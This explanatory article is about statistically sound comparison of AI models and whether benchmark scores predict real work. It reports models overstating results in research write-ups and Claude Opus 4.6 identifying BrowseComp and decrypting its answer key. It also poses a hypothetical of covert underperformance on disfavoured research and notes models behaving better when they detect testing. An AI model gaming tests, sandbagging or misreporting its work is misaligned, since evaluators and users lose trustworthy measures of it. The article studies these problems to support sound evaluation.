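| Change one condition | Now count on a clock with eight hours, so that 8 becomes 0 and 9 becomes 1. Is 8 possible? | Yes. For {0, 1, 3}, the sum 9 now coincides with 1, which leaves 8 members. |
| Ask for something unpublished | A related question from the expert's own unfinished work | The expert's own proof |

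A model that gives in to any objection will fail the fourth question, but one that has simply learned to stick to its answers may fail the fifth, where the correct answer changes from no to yes.

The numbers here are small enough to check by hand, and the leading models should get nearly all of the answers right. For a real comparison, the expert would use larger sets and longer sums until the models began to fail. To keep the last question private, the expert can use a service that doesn't retain data, as Abouzaid and colleagues had their authors do.

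### From 20 verdicts to a measurement

Suppose that the expert prefers model A on 15 of the 20 ladders and model B on five. If the expert had no real preference, each verdict would be like a coin toss. The chance that A would win at least 15 times is then

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 = 0.021

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 wins. The two-sided sign test doubles the probability because a 15 to 5 result in favor of B would have been just as surprising. This gives p = 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 14 wins, p would be 0.12, so a single verdict can decide whether the result counts as significant.

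The sign test leaves out ties. If four of the 20 ladders ended in a tie and A won 12 of the other 16, p would be 0.08. Repeated runs of the same ladder don't count as extra verdicts either, because a model that misunderstands a topic will tend to misunderstand it each time. An expert who ran five ladders four times each would have only five verdicts, and p would be 0.06 even if A won all of them.

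Fifteen wins are fair evidence that this expert prefers A's answers on such topics, but they give only a rough estimate of how often, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 91% of similar ladders. They also don't show how often either model is right, because they record only the expert's preference.

Probing should come first when nobody knows where two models differ, for example when one of them is new or the field has no good benchmark. If the expert notices that model B keeps accepting false premises, the next step is a fixed test with, say, 100 new questions that contain a false premise and 100 similar ones that don't. Reusing the expert's original questions would exaggerate the difference, because the expert noticed it on questions where B happened to do badly.

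Someone who only needs to choose a model for one project can reasonably stop after questioning the models directly, especially if the questions came from that project. Anyone who wants to claim that one model accepts false premises twice as often as another, or to compare current models with future ones, needs a fixed test.

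## Running the test and deciding whether a difference is real

A fixed test supports a claim about two models only if both took it under known conditions and the gap between their scores is larger than luck would produce. The conditions come first because statistics can't show that one model had a calculator and the other didn't.

### What to hold equal or report

Artificial Analysis is a useful example because it tests dozens of models and publishes its settings in detail. In October 2026, it introduced version 5 of its index, which gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

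| What to record | How Artificial Analysis handles it |
|---|---|
| Exact model and date | Full version name, and a date on each article about results |
| Reasoning effort | Part of the model's label, such as "xhigh" or "max" |
| Tools | Allowed on six of the nine tests |
| Harness | Identical prompts in the index, and the companies' own software in a separate coding index |
| Attempts per question | Five on two of the smaller tests, three on three others, and one on the remaining four |
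| Time and money | Average time, cost and output per task, published for every model |
| Refusals | For some Claude models, a backup model answers, and the label mentions it |

The date of a score matters because tests change as well as models. On October 28, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Gemini 4 Carbon 59 points on the coding index and Claude Opus 5.5 62. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave them 55 and 58. Both scores fell by four points, probably because the index changed rather than the models. The newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 in November. Comparing that with Carbon's 59 from October would suggest that Google had made no progress, although Neon scored higher than Carbon on the same version of the index.

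Published scores can change within an afternoon. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) used archived copies to track changes to OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. At 2:23 p.m., the post gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m., the figures were 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI said that, with its fixes, the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. The gap between the models narrowed only slightly, from 8 percentage points to 7.4, but Astra's rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth.

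#### Effort and budget

Two models set to "max" effort may do very different amounts of work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same index score of 53, both at maximum effort. Astra produced 27,000 tokens per task at a cost of $3.26, while Fable produced 78,000 at a cost of $7.63. To account for this, testers can give both models the same budget in dollars or minutes, or run each at several settings and plot its score against its cost.

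The highest effort setting doesn't always give the best score. On GDP.pdf, the test with long professional documents, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at the more expensive xhigh. Carbon, the older model, scored 28.4%, so whether Neon beats it depends on which setting the tester picks.

#### Harness

Changing the harness can matter more than changing the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the default harness, while OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%. Most of the difference probably comes from a second harness, which keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

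Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, provides a smaller example. GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on it in Artificial Analysis' main index and 56% in the coding index, where it worked inside OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40% and 37%. The harness changed both scores by three points but left the gap between the models at 19 points.

Running the models in the same harness is the better way to find out which is stronger, but someone deciding which product to buy should test each model in the software that comes with it. Running one model in its maker's harness and the other in a plain one serves neither purpose.

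Less visible settings can also change a score significantly. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists several, including the permitted length of the text and the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Epoch AI once measured an average score of 55% for a model over 16 runs of GPQA Diamond, but another tester had published a different score for the same model. Epoch AI suspected that different settings caused the gap, but couldn't be sure because testers often don't report their prompt and temperature.

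### When only some models have tools

The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues is an example of how unequal test settings can make it hard to tell what caused a difference in scores. None of the models had tools on the three tests drawn from existing exercises. On the three expert-written tests, GPT-5.6 Sol worked with tools in Codex and Claude Fable 5 worked with tools in Claude Code, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

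| Test | Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable's lead after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | no tools | no tools | −2.3 points |
| PRISM-Physics | no tools | no tools | −3.0 points |
| UGPhysics | no tools | no tools | −3.1 points |
| HLE-Physics | tools | no tools | +10.8 points |
| CMT-Benchmark | tools | no tools | +7.1 points |
| CritPt | tools | no tools | +23.6 points |

Gemini leads Fable on every test run under equal conditions and trails on the rest. Tools may not explain the whole reversal, because the expert-written tests are also harder and Fable may be better at hard physics. On CritPt, Fable also ran at maximum effort and Gemini only at high effort. Statisticians call a difference of this kind a confound, because its effect can't be separated from the effect under study. Asking more questions wouldn't help, since every new question would have the same problem.

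The same confound affects Kimi K3, which beat Gemini by 6 to 12 points on all three expert-written tests but had tools, including web search. To separate the effects of the model and the tools, testers would have to run each model both with and without tools. The four scores on each test would show how much tools help each model and which model leads under equal conditions. If running all four combinations is too expensive, removing tools from every model is better than publishing a ranking in which only some had them.

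### Guessing and abstaining

On most tests, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing and may gain points by luck. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore get different scores because one guesses more.

AA-Omniscience is a test of 3,000 factual questions that measures this tendency. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

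wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. The leading models differed enormously in the autumn of 2026:

| Model | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | October | 50% |
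| GPT-6 Astra (max) | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | November | 59% |

The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers are false. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Dividing that by the 21% it doesn't answer correctly gives a rate of roughly 57%, even though no model scores higher on the test.

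A low rate doesn't prove that a model is good either. One of the lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that knows little and presumably declines to answer most of what it doesn't know. Testers also define the rate differently. In the week OpenAI published its 2% rate for GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model, evidently using a different definition.

#### How a penalty can reverse the order

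Take two invented models and 100 questions:

| Invented example | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Score without penalty | Score with one point off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Model B | 55 | 5 | 40 | 55 | 50 |

Model A scores higher when there is no penalty for wrong answers, but a one-point penalty puts Model B well ahead. With a penalty of t points per wrong answer, the two models tie when 60 − 30t = 55 − 5t, so Model B leads whenever the penalty is more than a fifth of a point.

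The penalty also determines when a model should guess. If a wrong answer loses t points and a right one earns one point, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − t(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is greater than t / (1 + t). Every guess is therefore worthwhile when there is no penalty, but with a one-point penalty a guess is worthwhile only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Testers who use a penalty should state it in the instructions, or the scores will partly reflect which model's guessing habits happened to suit the penalty.

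The October results contain a real reversal, in which Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly but Gemini 4 Carbon had the higher net score. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 54. Opus had a net score of 48, which, with its hallucination rate of 50%, implies that it answered about 65% correctly. By the same calculation as for the invented models, Carbon comes out ahead if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.6 points.

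This choice determined which model led the whole index that month, when Carbon had 59 points and Opus 58. The index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to not guessing. If that 5% had also gone to accuracy, Opus would have gained about 2.3 points on Carbon and taken first place.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every user. A researcher who checks every claim loses little from a wrong guess and may learn something from a right one. A nurse who looks up a dose between two patients needs a much higher penalty. It is best to publish the numbers of right, wrong and unattempted questions so that readers can apply their own penalty.

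More capable models don't necessarily guess more. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86%. GPT-6 Astra was later four points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with Sol's 92%. Effort may also affect the rate, since Carbon's is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium, which is another reason to report the effort setting with the score.

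### Models that recognize a test or hold back

A score is also misleading if a model solves a different problem from the one the tester set. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. After a long search, the model flagged the question as possibly artificial. It then checked known benchmarks for a match, identified BrowseComp, and decrypted the protected answers.

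Kirgis sees this as a sign of situational awareness, while others see dangerous misalignment. When comparing models, the motive matters less than the effect on scores. Ordinary contamination favors whichever model saw the questions in training, but this kind favors the model that is better at searching and programming. It can therefore make the stronger model look even further ahead at finding facts than it is. It also requires tools, so a model without them can't benefit.

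Testers should check the search logs for attempts to decrypt files as well as visits to benchmark pages, and drop the affected questions for both models. Counting those questions as failures would be too harsh, because the model might have found the answers without cheating if it had more time. Models recognizing a test is a bigger problem when the test measures behavior, such as whether a model deletes files without permission. A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, and dropping a few questions won't correct that.

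If a model held back, it would cause the opposite error. Suppose a model completes 16% of the graded items on a set of coding tasks when the instructions describe the work neutrally, but only 10% when they describe the same tasks as research of a kind that its training discourages, and its answers don't mention the difference in effort.

A tester who used only the second description would underestimate the model's ability by more than a third. If a rival model did equally well under both descriptions, the comparison would be unfair to the model that didn't. The low score would still be useful to a team that does that kind of research and wants to know how much of the work the model will do. Covert underperformance is harder to detect than an open refusal because it looks exactly like inability in the results.

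Testers can check for such an effect by giving each model the same tasks under two descriptions, one neutral and one that might lead it to hold back. Detecting a drop from 16% to 10% requires about 490 graded items under each description, according to the earlier sample-size formula for two separate percentages. The test needs more items if many of them belong to the same task.

### How large a gap luck can produce

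Suppose two models take a 198-question test, the same length as GPQA Diamond, under identical conditions. Model A gets 182 right (91.9%) and Model B gets 178 right (89.9%), a gap of two percentage points.

The simplest approach treats the two scores as separate samples. The standard error of the gap is then

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With p₁ = 0.919, p₂ = 0.899 and n = 198, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about ±5.7 points, nearly three times the 2-point gap between the scores.

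That calculation wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. Most questions were easy for both or hard for both and say nothing about which model is better:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 172 | 10 | 182 |
| A wrong | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 178 | 20 | 198 |

Only the 16 questions on which the models disagree, called discordant questions, separate them. The paired standard error uses just those:

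√[(10 + 6) − (10 − 6)²/198] / 198 = 0.020

The margin falls considerably, to about ±4 points, and the only extra requirement is keeping the results for each question. But the margin is still too wide to show that A is better.

McNemar's test checks the same thing more directly. If the models were equally good, each discordant question would be like a coin toss, as with the expert's 20 verdicts. The chance of at least 10 heads in 16 tosses is 14,893 / 65,536, or 0.227. Doubling it to allow for an equally large lead for B gives p = 0.45, so equally good models would produce a gap at least this large almost half the time. With 16 discordant questions, A would have needed to win 13 to 3, a lead of five points, for the result to count as significant.

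A p-value of 0.45 doesn't show that the models are equal, though. The test was too small to tell, since the paired interval runs from about −2 to +6 points and A could well be several points better.

How many questions would be enough? If a share s of the questions is discordant and the true gap is d, then the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is about

n = 7.84 × (s − d²) / d²

If 8% of questions are discordant and the true gap is two points, the test needs n = 7.84 × (0.08 − 0.0004) / 0.0004, or about 1,560 questions. Without pairing, each model would need a separate sample of about 3,200. Even with pairing, the test would be about eight times the size of GPQA Diamond.

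Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), an Anthropic paper that did much to bring these methods to AI testing, recommends analyzing paired differences for this reason. It also recommends calculating before the test how many questions are needed. Doing so afterward is of little use, because the money has already been spent and it is very tempting to call a small gap a "trend".

Readers should also check what an error bar represents. Epoch AI's main chart shows one standard error on each side of a score, a range that covers the true value only about 68% of the time. If two such bars are equally long and just touch, and the samples are independent, the p-value for the difference between the scores is about 0.16. A very small gap between the bars therefore doesn't indicate a statistically significant difference.

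### Repeated attempts

Because a model's answers vary, a single run mixes two kinds of luck, namely which questions are on the test and how the model happened to answer them that day. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the second kind without always eliminating it. For a test with n questions and k attempts at each,

standard error² = (V₁ + V₂/k) / n

V₁ is how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question, and V₂ is how much its results vary between attempts at the same question. More attempts reduce only V₂. Suppose a model scores 70%, with V₁ = 0.14 and V₂ = 0.07:

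| Invented example | Answers to grade | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one attempt each | 100 | ±9.0 points |
| 100 questions, five attempts each | 500 | ±7.7 points |
| 100 questions, unlimited attempts | – | ±7.3 points |
| 200 questions, one attempt each | 200 | ±6.4 points |

A second set of 100 questions would add more precision here than any number of repeats. This is why Artificial Analysis gives models one attempt at each of the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience. It gives them five at each of CritPt's 40 problems because new physics problems at that level are so expensive that repeats are the only affordable way to gain precision.

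Repeated attempts help more when measuring the gap between two models, because pairing already removes the difficulty that the models share. In the extreme case, where both models are equally likely to get each question right, five attempts per question reduce the margin on the gap from ±7.3 points to ±3.3. For each question, the tester subtracts B's share of right answers from A's, then calculates the average and its standard error from those 100 differences, rather than treating the 500 attempts as 500 questions.

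Repeated runs are still necessary as models improve. Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton found that newer models were much more accurate on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, but hardly more consistent from one attempt to the next.

Testers should also decide which quantity they want to measure before they combine repeated attempts. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) makes this point with a simulated model that is right 70% of the time on a single run, and warns that some ways of handling repeats measure something other than that single-run accuracy. Taking the most common answer can do this. If a model has a 70% chance of being right on every yes-or-no question, the majority of five attempts is right 84% of the time. That score is fair for a system that takes a vote of five attempts, but it overstates the accuracy of a model that users ask only once.

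Average scores can be compared fairly even when the number of attempts differs, because an extra attempt doesn't raise the expected average. Ansari and colleagues, for example, compared averages over four attempts with Artificial Analysis' averages over five. But comparing pass@4 with pass@5 would favor the model with five attempts.

The "bootstrap" in Indeed's title is a convenient alternative to the formulas. A program draws questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until it has a new test of the same size. It calculates the gap between the models on that test, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the confidence interval. The program has to draw whole questions, with all their attempts and both models' answers, to keep the models' results paired.

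#### What an index's margin covers

Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% margin of error of less than one point for an earlier version of its index, based on running some models more than ten times. That margin covers random variation between runs but not the choice of questions. The current index includes 40 physics problems, 66 command-line tasks and 70 scientific workflows, which together make up 35% of its weight. For a model that solves about half of the tasks on each of these tests, a different selection of equally good tasks could move the index by up to about three points either way. Part of that shift would cancel out when comparing two models that took the same tests.

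Whether the margin of error should include uncertainty from the choice of questions depends on the claim. The smaller margin, which leaves it out, is right for "Neon scored higher than Carbon on these nine tests" because that claim is only about a fixed set of tasks. For "Neon is better at professional work," the tasks are a sample of that work, and Neon's lead of 61 to 60 is far too small to support the claim.

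### Questions that belong together

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. AA-Briefcase, which is tied for the largest weight in the index, consists of 91 tasks in only four business scenarios. A model that misunderstands a scenario may fail many of its tasks for the same reason.

A standard correction for grouped questions divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. AA-Briefcase has about 23 tasks per scenario, so if r were only 0.1, its 91 tasks would carry as much information as about 29 independent ones. When comparing two models, r should be calculated from the differences between their scores, because difficulty that affects both equally cancels out. Miller found that accounting for this grouping can more than triple the standard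 error.

With four scenarios, even the corrected margin is a rough guess. Ten scenarios with nine tasks each would make a better test than four with 23 each, and would take about the same amount of grading.

Using many human graders can also make a result seem more precise than it is. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate ten models' answers to 62 questions, producing 29,140 ratings, or 2,914 per model. Yet the margin of error on Claude's overall score is more than four points either way. The researchers correctly based that margin on the 62 questions. More raters would have measured the answers to those questions more precisely, but wouldn't have shown how the models would do on others.

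The study is a weaker guide to which model is best. Participants rated how closely an answer matched one reference answer, so a correct answer that took another approach could get a low mark. The researchers also used each company's ordinary website, where the company controls the settings. They acknowledge both limitations.

### Comparing many models at once

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and a tester checked every pair at the usual 5% threshold, an average of 2.25 pairs would still appear to differ, and the tester would probably find at least one "significant" result.

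The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Aledhari and colleagues used, controls this risk. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 45 comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/45, or about 0.001, the next below 0.05/44, and so on until one fails. Neither that one nor any larger one counts as significant. For three comparisons with p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. The 0.01 passes and the 0.03 fails, so the 0.04 isn't significant either, although it is below 0.05.

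Aledhari and colleagues also tested whether models were practically equal, which an ordinary comparison can't establish. They decided that a difference of less than five points was too small to matter, then checked whether the data ruled out anything larger. Eight of the ten models scored within three points of each other. All 28 pairs among them passed the test, and 24 still passed with a stricter limit of three points. This is much more informative than reporting that the eight models "didn't differ significantly", which would also be true of eight very different models on a tiny test.

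The bootstrap can show how stable each place on a leaderboard is. In 10,000 resamples, Claude and Gemini always took the top two places, while the order of the other eight models kept changing. A list from first to tenth would have hidden this, so it is more honest to publish two groups or give each model a range of places.

Five effort settings, nine tests and ten subjects per test also multiply the comparisons, giving a company hundreds of chances to find a number on which its model leads. Gemini 4 Neon's result on GDP.pdf is a mild example. Neon's 61 points on the index come from the xhigh setting, but the five-point gain over Carbon that Artificial Analysis highlights on this test comes from the high setting. Readers could notice this because Artificial Analysis gave both figures. If it had published only the better one, they couldn't have known there was anything to correct for.

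Independent testers can also reach different results because they chose different tests. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI's index put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164, while Artificial Analysis had them tied. On software engineering, Epoch AI put Fable ahead by 167 to 164, while Artificial Analysis again had them tied. None of these results is wrong, but someone who had seen all four could cite only the one that suited them.

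The best protection against mistaking chance for a real difference is to write down one main comparison before running the test, specifying the two models, their settings, the test, how refusals will be handled and the smallest gap that would matter. Any other difference the tester notices is a reason to run another test on new questions.

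## Whether expert tests predict performance in real work

A laboratory that buys the model with the highest exam score is assuming that the score predicts performance in its own work. To check this, it would need to know how often a model that beats another on an expert test also does better than it in a specialist's own work.

### What evidence would answer the question

Researchers would have to rank a group of models by exam score, rank the same models by how well specialists work with them, and compare the two rankings. Kendall's τ, which the EuroExec study used to compare graders, gives the answer directly. If there are no ties,

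share of pairs in which the exam picks the better model = (1 + τ) / 2

A τ of 0 means 50%, no better than a coin toss, and a τ of 0.6 means 80%.

Such a study needs a fair number of models. With only four, even identical rankings on the test and in real work would give p = 0.08. Six models make 15 pairs, and rankings that agreed on 13 of them would still give p = 0.06. The specialists would also have to use every model on real tasks, with the model for each task chosen at random and its identity hidden from them.

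Hardly any published work comes close to testing whether expert-level tests predict performance in real work. In GDPval and EuroExec, experts graded finished answers to assignments that other experts had written in advance. METR's trial with software developers randomly assigned their real tasks to be done with or without AI, but it did not compare one model with another.

The nearest thing to a published correlation comes from Ho and colleagues, who found that models' ability on benchmarks accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of their time horizons. That is a correlation of 0.92. Both measures come from tests, so the correlation with real work is probably lower. If two measures follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, they agree on this share of pairs:

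1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

With r = 0.92, the share is 87%. But those models span several years of progress, and a buyer chooses among current leaders. Suppose the leaders' abilities are spread only one-fifth as widely, while the scatter around the trend stays the same. With u = 1/5, the correlation among the leaders is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²) = 0.43

and the two measures agree on only 64% of pairs. A test can therefore track progress over the years very well and still be a weak guide to which of two current models is better.

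A test can also rank models correctly without accurately predicting how well each one will perform at work. If every model did a tenth as well at work as its exam score suggested, the exam would still rank them perfectly. Most of the existing evidence is about the models' level of performance rather than their ranking, and much of it comes from software and AI research.

### METR's time horizons

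METR's best-known measure expresses a model's ability as an amount of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR's researchers, defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays experts to do a range of tasks and times them, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

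Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve again, with difficulty measured by the logarithm of the time a person needs. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. These hours measure how long a person needs for the task, and the model may need only minutes.

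METR's update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the seven-month doubling time METR estimated in 2025.

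Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend, especially for the strongest models, because few tasks are hard enough for them to fail. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

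Longer tasks should help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few good programmers can take a month off from their jobs. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has guessed human times, instead of measuring them, more often for long tasks than for shorter ones.

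*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, tested how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's averages also leave out failed human attempts, and accounting for them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

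Each doubling of the time horizon also doesn't represent an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026) analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

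### Work that is hard to check

METR's update also covered work where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

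The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while the models of a year ago were "clearly below" it. A model must therefore be able to meet METR's bar without being useful to its staff. Even so, models have clearly improved in a year at work that has no answer key.

A model can solve very hard software tasks and still show poor judgment in open-ended research. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tried, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability. But on a more open-ended research task, the model misjudged which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several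 weeks.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by November, according to OpenAI, agents finished 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. Both statements can be true, because a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail at more than half of those that take a few hours.

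On METR's tasks, however, the best models succeed about as often when the work takes a person a week. By this rough comparison, the tasks they can handle on the test are more than ten times as long as those they can handle in OpenAI's real work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds an even larger gap at a success rate of 80%, where time horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The figures imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

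The size of Naam's gap, a factor of 33, is doubtful. The benchmark horizons he uses were extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured by METR, and he acknowledges that critics question whether the index suits this purpose. Some of the tasks that researchers delegated may also have been impossible for anyone. But only a very large error could explain away the whole gap, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones.

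One reason for such gaps is that people may reject work that passes a test. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. At that rate, a model that passes 80% of the tests might produce acceptable work on only 40% of the tasks. The ranking of models would stay the same if maintainers rejected the same share of each model's changes, but that isn't a safe assumption because some models write tidier code than others.

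Measures of a whole company's progress can also rely on benchmark scores. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's work on AI research. Part of the evidence is the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which consists of benchmark scores, so the assessment can't independently confirm that those scores predict useful work. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 described the model as "far from substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers.

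### Two trials of AI research

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent an AI training method as good as a recent human-developed one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 15% of the improvement that the human method did, and Claude Fable 5's produced 2%.

The two models' exam scores are much closer than their gains in Epoch AI's test. On the six physics tests that Ansari and colleagues corrected, both models scored at least 75%, and Sol led by 2 to 10 points. Sol also did better in Epoch AI's test, but the exam scores did not indicate that its gain would be seven times the other model's, or that both models would fall so far short of the human method.

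Physics questions don't test machine learning, and one invention is a small sample. Research results depend heavily on which idea someone happens to try, so another attempt could have produced a very different ratio. The agreement about the winner is also weak evidence, because a random guess would have been right half the time.

Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. This would not affect an exam score, because the grader compares the final answer with a key. A research manager has no answer key, so they may have to repeat the experiments to find out what the model achieved.

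Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem. They had already been exposed to the human method, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from a better ability to invent.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a broader trial in July 2026, giving agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A coding benchmark might have predicted that the agents could do the engineering, but it would not have measured the part of the work that determined its quality.

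Two projects are too few to show how often AI research fails, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. A larger trial should include papers by human researchers who are new to the question, without telling the judges who wrote each paper. If the judges also rejected most of the human papers, the agents' failures would be weaker evidence that they can't do research well.

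### Open problems in physics and mathematics

After finding that the leading models could answer most well-posed physics questions, Ansari and colleagues tested GPT-based agents on several open research problems in theoretical physics. The agents didn't fully solve any of them, and made considerably less progress than similar agents had made on open conjectures in mathematics.

The lack of a full solution is only weak evidence that physics is harder for AI than mathematics, because most attempts at open mathematics problems also fail. In October, OpenAI fully solved about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. If each physics problem had the same 6% chance of being solved, agents that tried five would solve none 73% of the time (0.94⁵). They would have to try about 49 before the chance of solving none fell below the usual 5% threshold. The auditors' judgment that the agents made less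 progress in physics is better evidence, since it draws on the auditors' knowledge of the field.

AI has also helped with physics research when physicists guided it more closely. Schwartz wrote a paper with Claude, and Ansari and colleagues cite another case, in which AI helped solve an open problem in theoretical physics. Their own trials therefore show a limit of agents working in a particular way in 2026, not a general inability of AI to contribute to physics.

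In mathematics, AI has settled questions that had defeated people for decades. The results that Ansari and colleagues cite from 2026 include these:

- **The unit distance conjecture.** Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, and AI disproved this.
- **The Jacobian conjecture.** This was a claim about when a map made of polynomials can be undone by another such map. AI contributed a counterexample.
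- **The Navier–Stokes equations.** OpenAI published a proof that solutions of these equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time.

An exam score alone could not have shown that models were capable of this, because an exam whose questions have known answers cannot measure whether a model can go beyond what is already known.

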